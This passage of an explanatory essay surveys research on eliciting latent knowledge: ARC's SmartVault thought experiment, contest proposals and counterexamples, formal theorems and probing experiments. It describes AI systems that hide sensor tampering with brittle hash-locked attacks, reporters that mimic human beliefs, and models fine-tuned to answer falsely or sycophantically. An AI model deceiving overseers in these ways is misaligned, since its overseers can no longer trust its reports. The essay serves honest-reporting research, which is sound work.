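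With a five-cell D the dictionary is tiny. But suppose the objects are enormous spaceships, as players call patterns that travel across the grid. The dictionary has to record every cell, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The rules for a bigger spaceship may be hardly longer than those for a small one. With invented costs of *n* units for the dictionary and 100 × √*n* for the rules, where *n* is the number of cells in the object, the advantage changes sides:

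| Cells in the object | Direct translator's dictionary | Human simulator's rules | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 224 | Direct translator |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Human simulator |

Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about computing time, since the translator must compare every cell of the pattern with the grid.

The result depends on the large patterns having no short description. A spaceship that repeated one small motif a thousand times would need only a short dictionary entry, and the translator could keep its advantage. The authors also consider this lower-level kind of example unlikely. Still, they claim only that the reversal is possible, which is enough under their worst-case rules. They also think translation may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

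A predictor like this one also defeats a cleverer penalty, in which the developers penalise reporters that work with too many predictors. The direct translator works only with a predictor that stores its concepts in the places the dictionary expects, while a human simulator reads only the videos and the actions, so it works with many predictors. But a wrong reporter could memorise a description of the real predictor, simulate a human when attached to it, and give nonsense answers when attached to any other. Even a huge predictor is easy to memorise if it follows a few simple rules, as the Game of Life does. The predictor must also know which starting positions are likely, including those that contain humans, and this could make it much harder to memorise. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work but don't consider the question settled.

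### Making the AI keep human concepts

All these difficulties would shrink if the AI kept using human concepts. One proposal to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would add a term to the AI's own training loss that rewards it for having a network that people find easy to investigate. An AI with recognisable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score better than one without them. The proposal apparently came from Holden Karnofsky. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his contest proposals would have earned $15,000 if his seat on ARC's board hadn't made him ineligible.

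ARC replied that restricting an AI to human concepts could be uncompetitive for the same reason as AI-assisted science. If the net that predicts best is incomprehensible, the restricted AI will predict less well, and a developer who drops the restriction will do better. ARC granted that the idea might work in practice if the performance loss was small and developers agreed to accept it.

It is also unclear what the extra term should measure. If it rewards networks in which people find interesting things, training may produce neurons that look interesting but have nothing to do with the AI's predictions. ARC thought the proposal might work with a good enough definition of what to measure, but the research needed to find that definition would be most of the achievement. The builder would in effect have to show that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart with similar complexity and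 the same behaviour.

A commenter objected that this reply would also rule out penalties on the reporter, since every such penalty pushes training towards something that takes more resources. ARC answered with a rough example. If training the predictor takes 100 units of resources and training the reporter takes 10, doubling the reporter's share raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9%. Restricting the predictor's concepts, however, could weaken all of its reasoning. So for ELK, staying competitive mostly means not changing how the predictor is trained.

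### An interpretation that makes every answer true

A critic who approaches ELK from formal logic argues that even if training were guaranteed to produce a translator, that wouldn't be enough. On this account, the teacher's answers are a set of sentences, and the reporter is a dictionary that links their words to parts of the predictor's network. Training looks for a dictionary that makes the sentences true, and there may be many. The intended one links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. Another might link "diamond" to its representation of eggs and change the links for other words so that the teacher's answers are still true.

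More data and a penalty on complexity should remove most of these accidental fits, as the critic accepts. It is harder to remove a reporter that builds its dictionary to fit the answers it gives. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter could work out what the teacher would say, then construct an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. Its answers would be faithful translations by its own dictionary, but they would tell people only what they already believed.

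Such a reporter gives the same answers as a human simulator, so the breaker gains no new kind of wrong answer. But the objection shows that "translate honestly" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies which dictionary is right. Philosophers have a similar problem with human languages. *ELK Thought Dump* describes their "radical interpreter", an imaginary being who has all the information needed to work out what a language means but doesn't yet understand it. This being could consult the physical facts, while the people who train a reporter often can't find out whether the diamond is there.

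The critic would train the reporter on the work of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network computes its outputs. The experts would follow each of the predictor's concepts from the moment it formed, when it might be easier to understand. But the reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts made, and the critic admits that the field must advance a lot before the plan is workable.

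Christiano and colleagues see interpretability as closely related to their own approach. If a single neuron represented the diamond, either method could find it fairly easily. In the hard cases, a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and a reporter can easily make up the structure the experts are looking for. The experts would need a test to tell a real interpretation from an invented one. If they could define that test fully, the developers could use it directly as a loss function for the reporter.

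## Later proofs and experiments on whether correct labels are enough

An operator can label only the tricks she understands. Training on her labels protects the vault against the transistor attack only if the reporter generalizes from those tricks to ones she could never have planned.

### Whether hidden tampering resembles visible tampering

One reason for hope is that the two kinds of tampering may have a lot in common, such as exploiting the same unfamiliar physics or beginning with the same steps. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives the intuition. Anyone who takes over a camera has to specify what it will show. With a slightly different specification, almost the same actions would put something physically impossible on the screen, and a person would notice. That person could then treat every similar action sequence as suspect, including the one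 that produces a convincing picture, without knowing how any of them worked.

ARC's counterexample is a brittle attack, one that any small change would ruin. The AI's first action is to install a device that cuts the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions have a particular hash, a short code that changes if any action does. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have produced a visible attack, but with the device installed it just shuts the AI down, so there is no visible version for anyone to label. A chaotic environment could have a similar effect if a change at step 17 rules out something the attack needs at step 140. The hidden and visible attacks might still be alike in some abstract way that the AI represents, even if their actions look quite different to a human. If the owners reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, the search may be left with only brittle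 attacks.

The operator could also investigate the room afterwards, using experiments that an AI suggests. But an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors, so a strange result might not mean that anything was wrong before. Short experiments may be more trustworthy, since exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. ARC imagines a world where this fails, because tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. A 200-step attack then takes 10 steps to expose, but a 3,100-step attack takes 300, which is longer than a fresh 200-step attack. If the operator trusted only experiments too short for a fresh attack, the most thoroughly corrupted room would look the safest.

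In an entry to ARC's 2022 contest, Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter during training if its answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. Raising the screen takes a second on his first attempt and less time on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "in the room", so it would be penalised. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" hardly changes the internal state but reverses what the sentence means. The penalty would then fall on the direct translator, because its answers would correctly change a lot.

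The contest left the problem open. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes for overcoming every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and it describes a new counterexample to each main family of ideas. None of the winning families relied on better labels alone. Some other entrants proposed getting new labels from simulated worlds, where developers could look up what had really happened. ARC doubted that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and a reporter that translates directly inside a simulation might not do so outside it.

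### What the 2026 theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues formalize part of this dispute by modeling training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for a decision and a score. An AI answers a question about a variable Y. An evaluator makes a best guess, E, of Y, and the AI scores 1 if its answer equals E and 0 otherwise. The AI's answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the AI itself considers most probable. The AI is "robustly capable" if its answers have the highest expected score under every set of conditions being considered.

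Some of their results are encouraging. If the AI's observations are enough to determine the answer, then in almost all environments of the kind they study, a sufficiently capable AI's honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers during training therefore rewards honesty. The problems come from evaluators' mistakes, during training or later.

The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, somewhere in the training conditions,

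most probable E, given what the AI observes ≠ most probable Y, given what the AI observes

In such a case the AI can predict that the evaluator will answer wrongly, and it scores best by giving the same wrong answer. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and simulates the evaluator. The proof covers the agent's behaviour only where it is maximising the training score. A reporter could in principle copy the evaluator's mistakes in training and answer honestly elsewhere, unless one also assumes that it keeps pursuing the same score.

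Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. An agent whose goal is to give the true answer and an agent whose goal is to give the evaluator's answer both get perfect scores throughout training, but the second goes wrong wherever the evaluator would. If a training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it may produce the second agent.

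The theorem doesn't give a probability of ending up with the simulator. It relies mainly on the assumption of indifference, under which developers can't exclude any agent with a perfect record, including the simulator. A penalty on the reporter's computing time or complexity would violate that assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that such penalties would fail.

Friedl and colleagues do not discuss a human who operates the system, so applying their theorems to the SmartVault goes beyond their paper. Suppose the operator is also the evaluator. If she sometimes misjudges what her own plan did, and the reporter can predict when, her mistakes are learnable and Theorem 5.1 applies. If she labels every training case correctly, Theorem 5.2 applies, because she would still miss the transistor attack. The best-effort human simulator doesn't copy her exactly, but their more general lemma covers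 any goal that gets a perfect score in training and leads to very bad answers elsewhere.

The proofs also assume that the AI and the developers model the world with the same variables. An evaluator in this framework may fail to observe something, but she always has the concept for it. The theorems therefore leave open whether ARC was right about ontology mismatch, but they show that the honest reporter and the simulator can tie without it. Friedl and colleagues suspect that mismatch would make honesty difficult even to define, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be when the question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

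### When labels on understandable cases can be enough

Lang and Forré (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They ask how to infer a person's values from her feedback. This task differs from training a reporter but has a similar difficulty, because she scores what she believes happened. They propose modeling those beliefs.

In their model a person cares about certain features of a case. Her score is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she believes each is present times how much she values it. The correct score uses the same values with the features' actual strengths. In one of their examples, somebody reviews computer code and cares about, among other things, whether it is valid and whether it contains a vulnerability. Write *w* for the value she places on validity and *v* for the value, presumably negative, that she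 places on a vulnerability:

- One sample is valid but has a vulnerability that she overlooks, so she gives it a score of *w*.
- In another valid sample she spots the vulnerability, so she gives it *v* + *w*.

Subtracting the first score from the second gives *v*, so her feedback on the vulnerability she spotted can be used to correct her score for the sample whose vulnerability she missed. If she had never spotted a vulnerability, her scores would not determine *v*, and a system trained on them might even come to favour vulnerable code.

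This works only if the developers know what she believed about each sample. Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone a record of her beliefs, so Lang and Forré propose using an AI's internal representations instead. Their guarantee then needs several conditions:

- The person's values must be linear in her features, as in the sums above.
- A single linear map must translate the AI's representation of any case into the actual strengths of the human features. Nobody has to know the map, but it must exist.
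- A modified version of the AI must represent each labelled case as the person understands it, blind spots included, and the same map must turn that representation into her beliefs.
- The labelled cases must be varied enough that weighted sums of their representations, as the modified AI forms them, can reproduce the full AI's representation of every possible case. Any bad feature that can ever occur must therefore be one that the person sometimes believes she sees.

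The developers would fit a linear scoring rule to the modified AI's representations and then apply it to the full AI's representations. This method deliberately uses an imitation of human beliefs to interpret the labels, whereas in ARC's story the developers get the imitation by accident.

If a reporter could use the same trick, the operator would not need to label the transistor attack or understand its physics. She would only need to have recognised tampering in other cases, as long as the AI's representation of the attack translated linearly into "tampering". But this assumes away the hardest kind of ontology mismatch, where the AI's concepts are too messy for any simple translation. To support the assumption, Lang and Forré point to sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity linearly onto features that people can interpret. Such work makes a linear map plausible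 for some concepts in existing models, but an exact map for everything a person cares about, in an AI much more capable than she is, is a far stronger claim.

Lang and Forré consider the modified AI the most speculative part of the plan. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. It is unclear whether such a prompt would change the model's internal representations or only its output. They offer the whole plan as a preliminary idea for others to test.

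### Probes trained on easy questions

Researchers cannot directly measure a reporter's accuracy on attacks that nobody can label, because they need the right answers to score it. They can, however, withhold labels they already have. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using 96 small models of up to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

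The researchers then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. As in the SmartVault, the training labels were ambiguous, because "what is true" and "what the model will say" fit Alice's answers equally well.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best probing method averaged 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output, so the choice of layer could determine whether a probe learned to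 track the truth or the output.

This was encouraging for a method that trains only on trusted cases. But the models had learned Bob's mistakes through light fine-tuning on top of ordinary pretraining, and none of the questions, which covered subjects such as sums, cities and book authors, required a concept that humans lack. The hard questions were hard by measures like the size of the numbers.

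Such methods did much worse under some conditions in later tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried several techniques on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the techniques used no correct labels. The researchers trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material.

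They first added distracting features to school maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In a separate test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The result with the agreeing character is the closest of these to ARC's worry, because the methods often followed what somebody believed instead of what was true. It is still a crude version, since the prompt stated the opinion and no method had to work out what a careful human would conclude.

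Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 on the same ranking measure. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used those examples, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. A human operator could avoid this imbalance by staging as many attacks as she likes, but only of kinds she can think of.

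Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no factual answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. Maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in every method's scores, where 50% would mean that the method was equally confident about both. A reporter with this fault might answer confidently about things the predictor doesn't know. The study didn't include methods that fine-tune the whole model, or models that deliberately resist being read. The researchers also had the correct label for every factual case they scored.

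### Training for a better evaluator than any in the data

Developers could tell a reporter how good each label is, instead of hoping that it will generalise from easy cases. In 2022 some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest suggested numbering evaluators from careless to careful, tagging every label with its evaluator's number, and then asking the reporter for the answer of an evaluator more careful than any in the data. ARC objected that the simplest way to fit such data is to model how the labels arose for each number. Such a model may behave badly when given a number that the labelling process could never have produced.

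Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried something very similar. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a user had solved a one-digit addition correctly. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale *s* that ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If the user's answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing anyway. After training, the researchers described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0, a value not used in training. They compared the results with those from models trained without descriptions and models trained with shuffled descriptions, over nine runs each.

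| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine runs learned to follow the description well and the other three stayed sycophantic, a split that the averages don't show. Generalizing to an unseen evaluator was also a smaller step than it sounds, because the model was extending a pattern it had partly seen. The training data already included evaluators who rewarded the right behaviour, since honesty was rewarded more than agreement whenever *s* was below 1.

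In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on articles with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The original model scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often. So the labels limited the damage from slanted data but did not make the model more even-handed than it had been originally. The researchers treat the result as a rough indication because the grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles.

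Both experiments specified an ideal that people can easily describe and check. An operator could write "this evaluator notices every kind of tampering" in a prompt, but none of her labels would show how that evaluator would label a transistor attack. The reporter might interpret the phrase as the best human evaluator it can model, in which case ARC's objection would still apply.

### Chess concepts that people could learn

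If an AI could teach the operator its concepts, she could label more of its attacks herself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) offers some evidence from chess. AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. The researchers found features in its games that human games lacked. They then extracted new concepts from its internal representations and kept those that they could also teach to another AI.

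Four of the world's top grandmasters studied example positions for these concepts, along with parts of AlphaZero's search as an explanation. All four did better afterwards. So a network can hold useful concepts that experts lack, which makes the gap between human and AI concepts in ARC's SmartVault argument more believable. Experts can also learn at least some of these concepts in a limited time, which suggests that teaching could narrow the gap.

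It is unclear how far teaching people an AI's concepts could narrow the gap. The researchers kept only concepts that another AI could learn, which may have excluded the ones hardest to teach. Chess also has fixed rules and a board that both sides can see, so a grandmaster and AlphaZero already share the pieces, the squares and the meaning of checkmate. An operator might share less than that with an AI whose model of the physical world is very different from hers, and she would have to learn its concepts with little enough effort to keep the method competitive.
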